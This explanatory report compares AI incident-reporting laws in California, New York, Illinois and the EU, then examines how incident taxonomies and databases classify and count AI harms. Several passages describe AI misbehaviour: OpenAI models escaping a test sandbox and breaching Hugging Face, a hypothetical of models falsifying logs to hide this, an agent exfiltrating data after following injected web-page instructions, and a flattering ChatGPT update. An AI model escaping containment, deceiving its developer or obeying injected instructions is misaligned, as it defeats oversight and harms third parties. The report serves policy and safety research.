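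Companies would also have had to report four kinds of event in which nobody was hurt, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These were a frontier model acting without a user's request, its weights escaping or being obtained by the wrong people, a critical safeguard failing, and someone using the model without permission. This was much closer to how aviation authorities treat near misses.

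Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite most of it to match California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* made those changes, copying California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 to just over 50, which makes the law stricter on that point, but it dropped three of the four kinds of harmless event, keeping only a model's deception of its developer. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law exempts academic research at New York's universities.

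The legislators did keep their shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and requiring reports only once an incident had definitely taken place. New York instead gives companies 72 hours, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The difference is greater than the two deadlines suggest, because a company can delay "discovering" an incident by investigating slowly, but can't so easily delay forming a reasonable belief.

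OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have been reportable, but it illustrates the timescales. If the reporting deadlines had run from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, New York's would have passed on 15 August and California's on 27 August, two weeks before the company told the Australian agency.

Illinois uses the same definitions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a company to report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, again within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief. From 2028, large developers must also pay an independent auditor to check each year that they comply with the law's safety and transparency requirements.

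### Four cases under all the laws

The 737 MAX crashes and Robodebt came before all of these laws. California's law and part of the EU's were in force by the time of the Minab strike and the Hugging Face breach, but New York's and Illinois's were not. Minab and Robodebt happened outside the EU and the United States. The table shows how each law would apply if it had been in force and had jurisdiction. It also includes New York's original bill.

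| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | New York's original bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike | No: military use | No: people approved the strike | No: people approved the strike |
| 737 MAX-type control failure | No: fixed rules, and aviation law covers aircraft | No: not a frontier model | No: not a frontier model |
| Robodebt-type system | Not with a fixed formula; probably yes with a trained model | No: not a frontier model | No: not a frontier model |
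| Agent that breaches an outside company | Arguable: depends on the harm and on the exemption for testing | Probably not: no injury, small losses, no clear deception of the developer | Probably yes |

Minab easily passes the American laws' threshold of 50 deaths, and Maven contained a language model that may well have been large enough to count as a frontier model. But the strike doesn't meet the laws' conditions on the model's conduct. Claude didn't help to build a weapon of the listed kinds or evade anyone's control, and people reviewed and approved the target. The exclusion for lawful federal activity may therefore not be needed. Whether the strike was lawful is disputed, but a court that found it unlawful would still have to find that the model had done one of the three listed things. In the EU, the military exclusion rules the strike out. The exclusion mentions AI systems and not general-purpose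 models such as Claude, but that probably makes no difference, because the Act defines a serious incident as something an AI system causes, and the system here was a military one.

Replacing the 737 MAX's MCAS software with a trained model would change little under these laws. The software would then be an AI system, but the EU would still leave it to aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that the July 2026 changes also amended the civil aviation regulation and moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that defers to other legislation. American state laws would cover the model only if its training reached 10²⁶ operations, far more than a stall-prevention system would need.

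The crashes would still be reported under EU aviation rules, which already require airlines and manufacturers to report safety problems within 72 hours, including those that could have endangered an aircraft but didn't. The Lion Air flight that landed safely the evening before the first crash would qualify under those rules but not under any of the AI laws.

Robodebt comes closest to the kind of system the EU meant to cover. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI with which public authorities "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits, and reclaiming benefits was all Robodebt did. It falls outside the Act only because dividing a year's income by 26 isn't AI. If a trained model had estimated the debts, the wrongful demands would probably have breached EU limits on fully automated decisions about people. The government, as the system's developer, would then have had 15 days to report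 them, or 10 once it had reason to link the system to a suicide.

The American laws would probably not cover even the version Goedecke predicted, with an agent in charge. If the agent ran on a frontier model and nobody supervised it, demanding money that people didn't owe would look something like theft by false pretence, which is on California's list. But the Australian government collected only about US$560 million, and theft requires a dishonest intention, which a court might hesitate to find in software.

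The agent breach is the reverse of Minab. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, their conduct fitted California's description of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The breach could then count only under the clause on deception. The models escaped an isolated test environment, which is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. If they had also falsified their logs to hide the break-in from OpenAI, the clause might well have applied, because the company had designed the test to measure their hacking ability, not to provoke deception.

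New York's original bill would very probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, because a model did something nobody had asked for and a critical safeguard failed. OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but that would have been hard to defend because the models had just broken into another company.

In the EU, the breach would fall under the reporting duty for general-purpose models. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and credentials, but that loss counts as a serious incident only if it seriously harmed property or broke data protection law. OpenAI could also rely on the exemption for testing before release, at least for the unreleased prototype, though a test that reaches another company's live systems has arguably become a test in real-world conditions.

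### Few companies and few events

The first argument for narrow laws is that companies can tell whether they are covered. A company needs only two numbers, its training computation and its revenue, to know whether California can fine it for failing to report. It doesn't have to decide whether its software "infers". The law also leaves small companies alone. The blog post *RTFB The RAISE Act* points out that New York's original bill would have required nothing of the state's 9,000 startups, which critics had invoked. The few companies that do have duties can afford to comply, and they build the models most likely to help someone make a biological weapon.

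In SB 53's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems without burdening companies behind the frontier, and they conceded that smaller models might need a law later. A state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for future regulation.

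Mengesha and colleagues think these reporting laws are far too narrow. The laws of California and New York apply to only a handful of developers. The EU's law reaches further, but they think its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. EU reports also go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents, so the vast majority of AI systems in use fell outside any reporting scheme. Illinois has since passed its law, but it covers much the same companies as California's.

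Critics of AI reporting laws overlook some reporting under older kinds of law. America's road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and aircraft and medical devices have long had their own reporting systems. A death caused by a faulty machine is therefore quite likely to appear in somebody's records. But their criticism holds for harms that no older regulator monitors. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects ten thousand tenants in Ohio, no AI reporting law requires anyone to report it. California's definition also excludes a mass shooting in which a chatbot advised the shooter if 50 or fewer people die or are seriously injured. It probably excludes larger shootings too, because a person does the shooting.

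The arguments for narrow laws are good reasons to cover few companies, but they don't justify requiring those companies to report so few events. OpenAI would not find it a burden to tell an emergency agency that its models had broken into another company, since it published the fact anyway. If the purpose is to learn about catastrophic dangers early, a law that mostly requires reports only after an injury is badly designed. New York's original bill, which covered few companies but many events, seems the better model. Its wording did need work, because agents constantly do small things that nobody asked for, and companies would have had to guess which of them were evidence of greater risk. But the legislature could have tightened that wording without removing nearly every event that comes before an injury.

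Even the reports companies make will add little to public records. All three states exempt them from freedom of information laws and will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

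## How incident taxonomies are built

Since the reporting laws will add so little to public records, anyone who wants to know how AI systems usually fail still has to rely on the public databases. A database entry is mostly a short description with news articles attached. Someone has to sort the entries before anyone can say that one kind of failure is more common than another. An incident taxonomy supplies the categories and the rules for using them.

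Building one takes about eight steps. Suppose a health ministry wants to know why chatbots give people dangerous medical advice:

1. Choose a purpose. The ministry wants to prevent bad advice, so it needs to know causes more than it needs a count of injuries.
2. Fix the unit. The ministry could count patients or bad answers.
3. Write inclusion rules. It might leave out advice that nobody followed.
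4. Choose the dimensions, which are the separate questions that coders (the people who assign the labels) answer about each case. One could be what was wrong with the answer, and another whether the patient also saw a doctor.
5. Define the categories within each dimension, with borderline examples.
6. Have several people code the same cases without consulting each other.
7. Measure how often they agree.
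8. Rewrite the definitions that caused disagreement, and code again.

### Deciding what to code

The news report is the simplest unit to count, but the number of reports mostly reflects press attention, so the AI Incident Database groups reports under numbered incidents. Its founder, Sean McGregor, explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that collecting several reports of an incident preserves different viewpoints, which matters because people often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly. The incidents originally had no titles, partly because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on them.

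Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to file a later lawsuit or a second newspaper's story under the original incident. Their guide also lets editors record a long campaign as one incident and some of its episodes as separate ones. This helps readers find a particular episode, but anyone adding up the entries has to avoid counting the same events twice.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader unit for its 487 records about AI agents. A record can be an event, a campaign or a security flaw. If attackers later exploit a catalogued flaw, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a new question about whether anyone was harmed.

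Inclusion rules can cover the evidence for an incident as well as its subject. Kumar and colleagues admit a record only if they can retrieve a source and quote the words that establish what happened. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test. They also leave out deepfakes and biased outputs, because neither involves anything specific to agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between agents and their users, excluded 255 of the 950 incidents its researchers screened.

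Coders also need an option for incidents that fit no category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts incidents into 20 kinds of security weakness in language models, and treats "out of scope" as a correct answer for an incident such as a biased hiring tool. Without that option, coders would have to put the hiring tool in a category that doesn't fit.

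Category definitions have to cover cases that sound trivial. Hoffmann and Frase count even scraped skin as a physical injury. They also imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light because of the angle of the sun. The label for this failure depends on whether it harms or endangers anyone. Coders record a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty.

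### CSET's AI Harm Framework

Hoffmann and Frase's framework grew out of a year their institution, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), spent annotating about 100 incidents. It defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that experienced the harm, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system and the harm. The link must pass the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system. The system does not have to malfunction, so deliberate misuse can qualify.

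Cases that lack one of the elements show how the framework works.

| Case | Missing or doubtful element |
|---|---|
| A driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall in 2017 because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check | The link, because the AI's behaviour did not lead to the crash |
| A Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball | The harm, because people can reasonably disagree about whether anyone suffered any |
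| A formula that American doctors used for decades underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients | The AI system, because the formula had fixed rules |

The kidney formula is excluded only because CSET ruled out statistical and rule-based methods when it adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database. Under a wider definition, the formula would count as a case of AI harm that probably affected tens of thousands of people.

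CSET's version for the database also requires the entity affected by a tangible harm to be someone an investigator could in principle identify, while for an intangible harm a description of the group is enough. For example, Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks, so the group is people with those names.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

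CSET's labels describe the harm but include little about its technical cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to add that information. Coders record what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and can often find out the method, but they usually have to infer the cause of the failure.

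GMF marks each label as "known" or "potential". For the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, a coder would probably record face recognition as a known goal and a neural network as a potential method, since most modern face-recognition systems use one. The coder might add distributional bias as a potential cause, meaning the training photographs did not represent people like him well enough. Coders also save their reasons and the passage they relied on, so an editor can upgrade or remove the label if, for example, a lawsuit later reveals the training data.

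The main risk is that people who download the data will ignore the markers and treat educated guesses as findings. GMF is also of little use when the technology works as intended. A convincing deepfake harms people without any technical failure, and Paeth and colleagues conclude that coders needn't apply GMF to such cases.

### MIT's taxonomies and AIAAIC's

The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy has three dimensions:

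- Entity: whether a human, an AI system or something else is the main cause.
- Intent: whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or unclear.
- Timing: whether the problem arose before deployment, after it or at some other time.

These three factors have three options each, which allows only 27 combinations, so a coder can finish a case in a minute or so. The domain taxonomy is much more detailed, with 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

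Golpayegani and colleagues report that MIT's researchers organised 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Those frameworks mostly describe what might go wrong. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether such categories suit records of actual incidents.

MIT built a related taxonomy of ways to reduce risk from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. When Popchanovska and colleagues used it to label what organisations did after real incidents, 40% of their labels (9,629 of 23,994) described responses it didn't cover. They added four categories, including "Avoidance & Denial", which frameworks on good risk management had understandably left out.

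*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) introduced AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, which has nine categories and 69 subcategories. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, including AIAAIC's founder, designed the taxonomy for the general public as well as specialists and tested it on reported incidents. It covers harms to people and societies, including loss of autonomy, reputation, money and civil liberties. The many subcategories help someone searching for one kind of harm, but they also give people classifying incidents more boundaries to disagree about. Abercrombie and colleagues warn that separating direct from indirect effects, or tangible from intangible ones, is "trickier than first meets the eye".

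### Taxonomies for agents

An agent's failure can begin with its training, a web page it read or a password that someone gave it. News reports seldom say which. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrowed from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back through supervision to the airline's management. Their framework divides causes into three groups:

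- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, an unnecessary permission or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest in time to the harm, and the other two groups of factors bring them about.

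Suppose an agent follows malicious instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter for such instructions is a system factor. The developer can add a filter, and the user's employer can block the site.

Ezell and colleagues also say that testing each explanation requires logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public databases rarely contain any of this. Even a developer may remain unsure what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

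The Agent Incident Registry draws on public sources, so Kumar and colleagues record details that those sources usually contain: the AI's causal role, how the event came to light, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

| AI's role | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| Someone attacked or exposed the AI | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
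| Someone only got the AI to produce something in a test | 2 | 0 |

Keeping these dimensions separate prevents some bad conclusions. The share of records that involve real harm depends heavily on how each event came to light. Security researchers report many flaws before anyone suffers, and only five of the registry's 285 records from their disclosures and demonstrations involve real harm. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, against 8% of those about assistants. This gap doesn't establish that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous, because the mix of sources also differs sharply between levels of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn that the effect of autonomy itself cannot be inferred from the data.

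### The Uber crash in three taxonomies

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a good test because investigators published so much about it. The MIT labels in this table are the machine-assigned ones on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page. The CSET and GMF labels come from applying the published rules to the investigators' findings.

| | CSET | GMF | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A named person died; tangible harm event; the car recognised her late; a human could intervene | Goal: autonomous driving (known). Method: learned perception (known). Cause: poor handling of pedestrians away from crosswalks (known) | AI; unintentional; post-deployment; lack of capability or robustness |
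| What they reveal | Who was harmed, and that the AI's behaviour led to it | What engineers needed to fix | How the crash compares with other incidents |
| What they omit | Why the car recognised her late | What the safety driver was doing | The safety driver, and the specific fault |

GMF classifications depend heavily on when an incident is coded. In 2018, after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, news reports relied on anonymous sources for the claim that a software problem had caused the crash, so a careful coder would have marked the cause as potential. In November 2019 investigators released more than 400 pages of documents, and Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. A coder could then mark the cause as known.

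MIT's labels are the quickest to compare, but they are also the easiest to dispute. MIT lists AI as the main cause, but the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. At least six of the 25 news reports attached to the entry have headlines about the driver streaming a television show. The "post-deployment" label is also debatable because Uber was still testing the car.

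None of the three taxonomies has an obvious place for Uber's decision the year before to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The aviation method that Ezell and colleagues borrowed from would have a place for it, because it includes levels for supervision and the organisation. Anyone who relied only on the table's labels to prevent another crash would probably improve the software but not change the staffing.

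### Measuring whether coders agree

If two careful people put the same case in different categories, statistics based on those categories depend on who classified the cases. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, CSET had two annotators classify every incident independently, and the classifications then went through peer review and random quality checks.

The percentage of cases on which coders agree can mislead when one category is very common. Suppose two coders each read 100 incidents and each label 95 as unintentional and five as intentional. They give the same label to 92 incidents, which sounds excellent. But two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 90.5% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.905. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

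kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each coder called five incidents intentional, but they had only one in common.

Published figures for agreement between labels vary a good deal. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures in the services that run AI models for users. Two raters tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases and revised it. Five engineers then labelled the full set, and a second round of labelling on 31 cases matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. This is close to the best one could hope for, because the engineers had only four broad causes to choose from and presumably had much better information than a newspaper article provides.

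*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, is a more typical case. Its coders measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing any differences. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle missing labels. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the type of failure. That fits the sources, since reporters can usually say who was hurt but often have to guess why.

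*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between two coders (a kappa of 1.00) on a sample of 20 incidents. This is limited evidence of reliability, because two people who agree on only 86% of cases in the long run would still match on 20 in a row about one time in twenty. The coders were the author and another engineer who had written related work that the paper cites, so they may have shared assumptions that other coders would not make.

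Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure for their registry. Their second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, and people tend to accept an answer they can see. The team instead marked 113 records in which the AI's role was debatable and recalculated their results under different assumptions. They had found real harm in 33% of the records in which an agent acted, but the figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one settles the debatable cases. For most readers, that range is more useful than a kappa because it shows how much disagreement could change the result.

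Agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two people who read the same mistaken article will probably make the same mistake. In the OWASP study, three language models classified 6,639 incidents independently, and the researchers sensibly treated disagreement between them as a sign that a case was ambiguous. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people with different backgrounds.

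### What editors learned from using them

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database and examined how people applied the CSET and GMF taxonomies to them. They found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators' culture and experience influence how they judge a case. Annotators agreed most often about deaths and least often about intangible harms. CSET eventually stopped distinguishing intangible harms that had occurred from those that might occur, because news reports rarely contained enough detail.

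Dating incidents was difficult from the start. It is unclear when the tax authority introduced the faulty algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and families were still suffering long after the accusations stopped. CSET's rule is to enter the earliest date and mark it if it is an estimate. Even a simple event can be misdated. The database lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights under August 2014, but Hoffmann and Frase place the near-collision in that entry in 2016. The earlier date is almost certainly a mistake, since Uber had no self-driving cars on the road in 2014.

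Repeated failures of the same product are hard to tell apart. News reports about a series of car crashes often lump them together without the technical details needed to distinguish them. Paeth and colleagues recommend grouping such cases as variants, and they think specialised databases, such as one devoted to political deepfakes, can help.

Harms to society are the hardest to classify. One entry concerns a claim that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the 2020 result. No particular viewer was clearly harmed, and whether society was harmed depends on how one judges the effect on politics. The editors include such cases but concede that these are the hardest to compare with others.

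Even compulsory reporting would leave some facts missing, because a company may keep them secret or the logs may no longer exist. Coders have handled these gaps in different ways. GMF's coders infer a likely cause and label it as potential, while Kumar and colleagues leave the field empty. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* assumed the worst. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, it coded the advice as wrong, although nobody knew whether it was. This rule may help someone decide which dangers to investigate first, but it makes the data a poor guide to how much harm has occurred.

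### Overlapping categories

Many incidents fit more than one category. Hoffmann sorts the ways AI causes harm into six mechanisms, including AI failures and failures of human oversight, and the Uber crash involved both. MIT's domains overlap too, because some describe the harm and others describe who caused it. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money, a coder could file the case under misuse, misinformation or privacy.

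Sidhu and colleagues ask whether any taxonomy can have categories that cover every case and never overlap, yet are still detailed enough to be useful. The categories "someone died" and "nobody died" cover every case without overlapping, but an engineer would learn very little from them.

Hoffmann replies that overlapping categories are still worth separating if they call for different remedies. Better testing may reduce AI failures, but it won't keep a bored supervisor watching the road. Ezell and colleagues make a similar argument about an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. The function is part of the system, but it also expresses the task. They advise analysts to classify a fault under whichever category helps them find a fix.

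This is a good answer for people trying to prevent accidents, but it doesn't help with statistics. A claim that 30% of incidents are oversight failures means little if another analyst could reasonably have classified half of them differently. Allowing several labels per incident is more accurate, provided readers understand that the percentages may add up to more than 100. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* compromises by recording at most the two most severe harms, which keeps the data simple but discards any others.

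### Labels that go out of date

Incident categories based on what an AI system does tend to last longer than those based on how it works. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods from before the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Face recognition, by contrast, was a meaningful category in 2005 and still is, although the methods have changed almost completely.

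Adding new categories keeps a taxonomy current but makes old and new records harder to compare. Atherton and McGregor's guide expanded the database's vocabulary for AI agents, but editors don't have to update older entries. A rise in entries with the new labels could therefore be partly due to the change in labelling. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* supplemented the "agentic" tag with searches for 98 named products and for titles containing "agent" or "bot".

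Those researchers later checked 23 more incidents and found that all fitted the existing categories. This suggests that the taxonomy has no large gaps, but it can't rule out smaller ones. If one incident in ten needed a new category, there would still be about a 9% chance that all 23 fitted. The taxonomy may also fail to cover incidents involving next year's agents.

The best protection is probably to keep the original evidence with every label, as GMF and the Agent Incident Registry do, so that later researchers can recode the cases. Language models make recoding much less work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already uses one to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale. Ten of the 13 come from CSET's taxonomy, and the other three, which include psychological harm, are new. People still need to check a sample of the labels, because a machine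 also produced the one listing AI as the sole cause of the Uber crash.

### One standard or several

The argument for a single standard is that data with incompatible labels can't be combined. Hoffmann and Frase warn that analyses of different databases may lead to conflicting recommendations, and that nobody may be able to tell why. Golpayegani and colleagues also note that most of these taxonomies exist only as text in research papers or as spreadsheets, so computers can't easily match one taxonomy to another.

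The Uber crash supports the view of Sidhu and colleagues that one database can use several schemes. CSET's labels would help a regulator count deaths, and GMF's would help an engineer prevent them. A single scheme that served both would be too long for most people to complete.

Few people fill in the existing schemes completely either. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that the taxonomy fields in the AI Incident Database are optional, inconsistently filled in and underused. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. By March 2026 the database held 1,366. Researchers can publish a paper about a new taxonomy, but they get much less reward for applying an existing one to more incidents.

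A small compulsory core with optional taxonomies seems the most realistic arrangement. The core could be little more than CSET's four elements plus a date and the number of people harmed, with a way to mark each fact as known or uncertain. Hoffmann and Frase intended their framework to work roughly this way, with each organisation adding its own categories and documenting how they relate to the common ones. Each organisation could still define AI for itself, so databases could continue to disagree about cases like the kidney formula.

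## How definitions change the number of incidents

In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 14,530 entries, about ten times as many. Mengesha and colleagues, who compared the two databases, think both probably draw on many of the same news stories. Of the OECD's entries, 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards, which by definition have not yet harmed anyone.

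Leaving out the hazards reduces the ratio to about six to one. A definition that requires actual harm therefore excludes more than a third of the OECD's entries. Even the lower ratio is not an exact comparison, because the AI Incident Database's total includes near harms, which the OECD would usually classify as hazards.

Both collections have grown since. In mid-November the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,011 incidents and hazards, and the highest-numbered entry on the home page of the AI Incident Database was 1828. The database's entry numbers have stayed close to its count of incidents, though they don't match it exactly.

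### Human editors and news clusters

The AI Incident Database depends on what people send in. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Richards and colleagues found that most contributors submit a single report, while a handful, led by current and former editors, have submitted hundreds. Most contributors happen to come across an article and pass it on.

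The number of incidents in the database partly depends on what a few people had time to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election had prompted Atherton, an editor of the database, to work backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents, or about a tenth, concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

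Many of the new entries also concern old events. For example, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, which followed a face-recognition match, took about five years to reach the database. A chart of incidents by the date they happened can therefore look quite different from a chart by the date editors added them, and the counts for recent years in the first chart will keep rising as editors add past incidents.

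The OECD's monitor starts with about 1,000 clusters of AI news a day and keeps 10 to 30 of them, according to the OECD's description of its method. Language models sort the clusters and then label every article in them separately. If the labels differ, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. A further check compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether the event is new.

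The system can add articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. This affects important events most, because journalists return to them for months as investigators report and victims sue. Duplicates can also appear on a single day. For example, two entries dated 12 November concern suspected cheating with AI glasses in the same South Korean accountancy exam.

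The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also counts things that few people would call events. Its recent hazards include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and Norway's decision to restrict new data centres. One recent incident is Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor got back. The AI Incident Database might accept the deletion, but its editors would reject the forecast because nothing has happened yet.

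### One school strike in two databases

The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Minab school strike, incident 1492, with two news articles attached. The entry lists Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated, but it says only that the military used Maven in planning the campaign, and it attributes no particular mistake to either system. One of the articles, a Guardian piece, argues that AI was blamed for a failure that wasn't its own. Editors added the entry in May at the earliest, more than two months after the strike.

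In the OECD's monitor, the entry dated the day of the strike, *US Uses Anthropic AI in Lethal Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), covers the whole bombing campaign and describes the AI's specific role as "unclear". *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026), dated three days later, reports that American and Israeli forces had used Claude to automate and speed up an operation of around 900 strikes. The next day's entry, *AI Systems Used in US and Israeli Military Operations Cause Lethal Harm* (2026), combines Iran and Gaza in one incident.

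At least four later OECD entries mention the school. The first is *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, followed by *AI Targeting Error*, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (April), and *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (June).

| Date of entry | What the AI did, according to the entry | Deaths at the school | Label |
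|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Maven's recommendations contributed to a mistaken attack | Over 175 | Incident |
| 18 March | Claude, reportedly, caused a fatal targeting error | 165 to 180 | Hazard |
| 14 April | Maven generated over 1,000 strike options, which the military used in attacks that included the school bombing | No figure | Incident |
| 9 June | Claude was reportedly involved, in a way that remains uncertain | About 120 children | Incident |

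The deaths in these entries add up to at least 460, although the highest reported toll for the strike is 182. The entries also differ on which system was involved and how much it contributed. The strongest claim, that Claude caused the error, came five days after the monitor had attributed a smaller role to Maven.

The 18 March entry describes a missile strike, so its "hazard" label looks absurd. The label probably came from the OECD's method, which gives an entry the most common label among its articles. The entry groups six Italian-language articles, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The models labelled three as hazards, one as an incident and two as background information. Only the article labelled as an incident described the strike, and the model that wrote the entry's title and summary evidently relied on it. A researcher who downloaded only incidents would miss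 this entry because it is listed with hazards, which are events that might happen but have not.

The single cautious entry is clearly better for counting. But the OECD's monitor is much faster, and its entries record how press accounts of the strike changed.

Even a count without duplicates gives every incident the same weight. Incidents 1477 and 1478 in the AI Incident Database are two scams in which someone used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to ask the owners for vets' fees. Together, they add twice as much to the total as Minab does.

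### Six stages between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples here are illustrative.

| Stage | What has to happen | A harm that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | Hiring software rejects a qualified applicant, who assumes that someone better got the job |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A patient gets the wrong dose from an AI-written chart, and the hospital blames a tired nurse |
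| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A lender replaces a biased credit-scoring model and deletes its old decisions |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A family settles a claim and agrees to keep it confidential |
| Capture | The database finds the report | A local newspaper covers the case in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Doctors use a fixed formula that underestimates kidney disease in Black patients |

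Definitions affect the number of incidents mostly at the last stage. They also affect attribution, because a hospital that thinks of AI as chatbots won't look for an AI failure in its dosing software. Even a database with the widest possible definition would miss the incidents lost at the first five stages.

Losses compound across the six stages. If cases of one kind of harm have a 90% chance of passing each stage, about 53% of them reach the database (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If the chance is 50%, fewer than 2% do. Two kinds of harm could therefore be equally common while one has 34 times as many entries as the other.

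Sudden, shocking harms to English-speaking consumers, such as a fatal driverless car crash or a chatbot reply that goes viral, are the most likely to be counted. Bias cases that victims take to court and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet are less likely to be counted, and slow harms to people with little money or influence are the least likely.

Fraud gives a rough idea of how many cases can go unrecorded. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, the complaints would represent about 92,000 victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for investment scams with deepfakes that year and found 21 entries.

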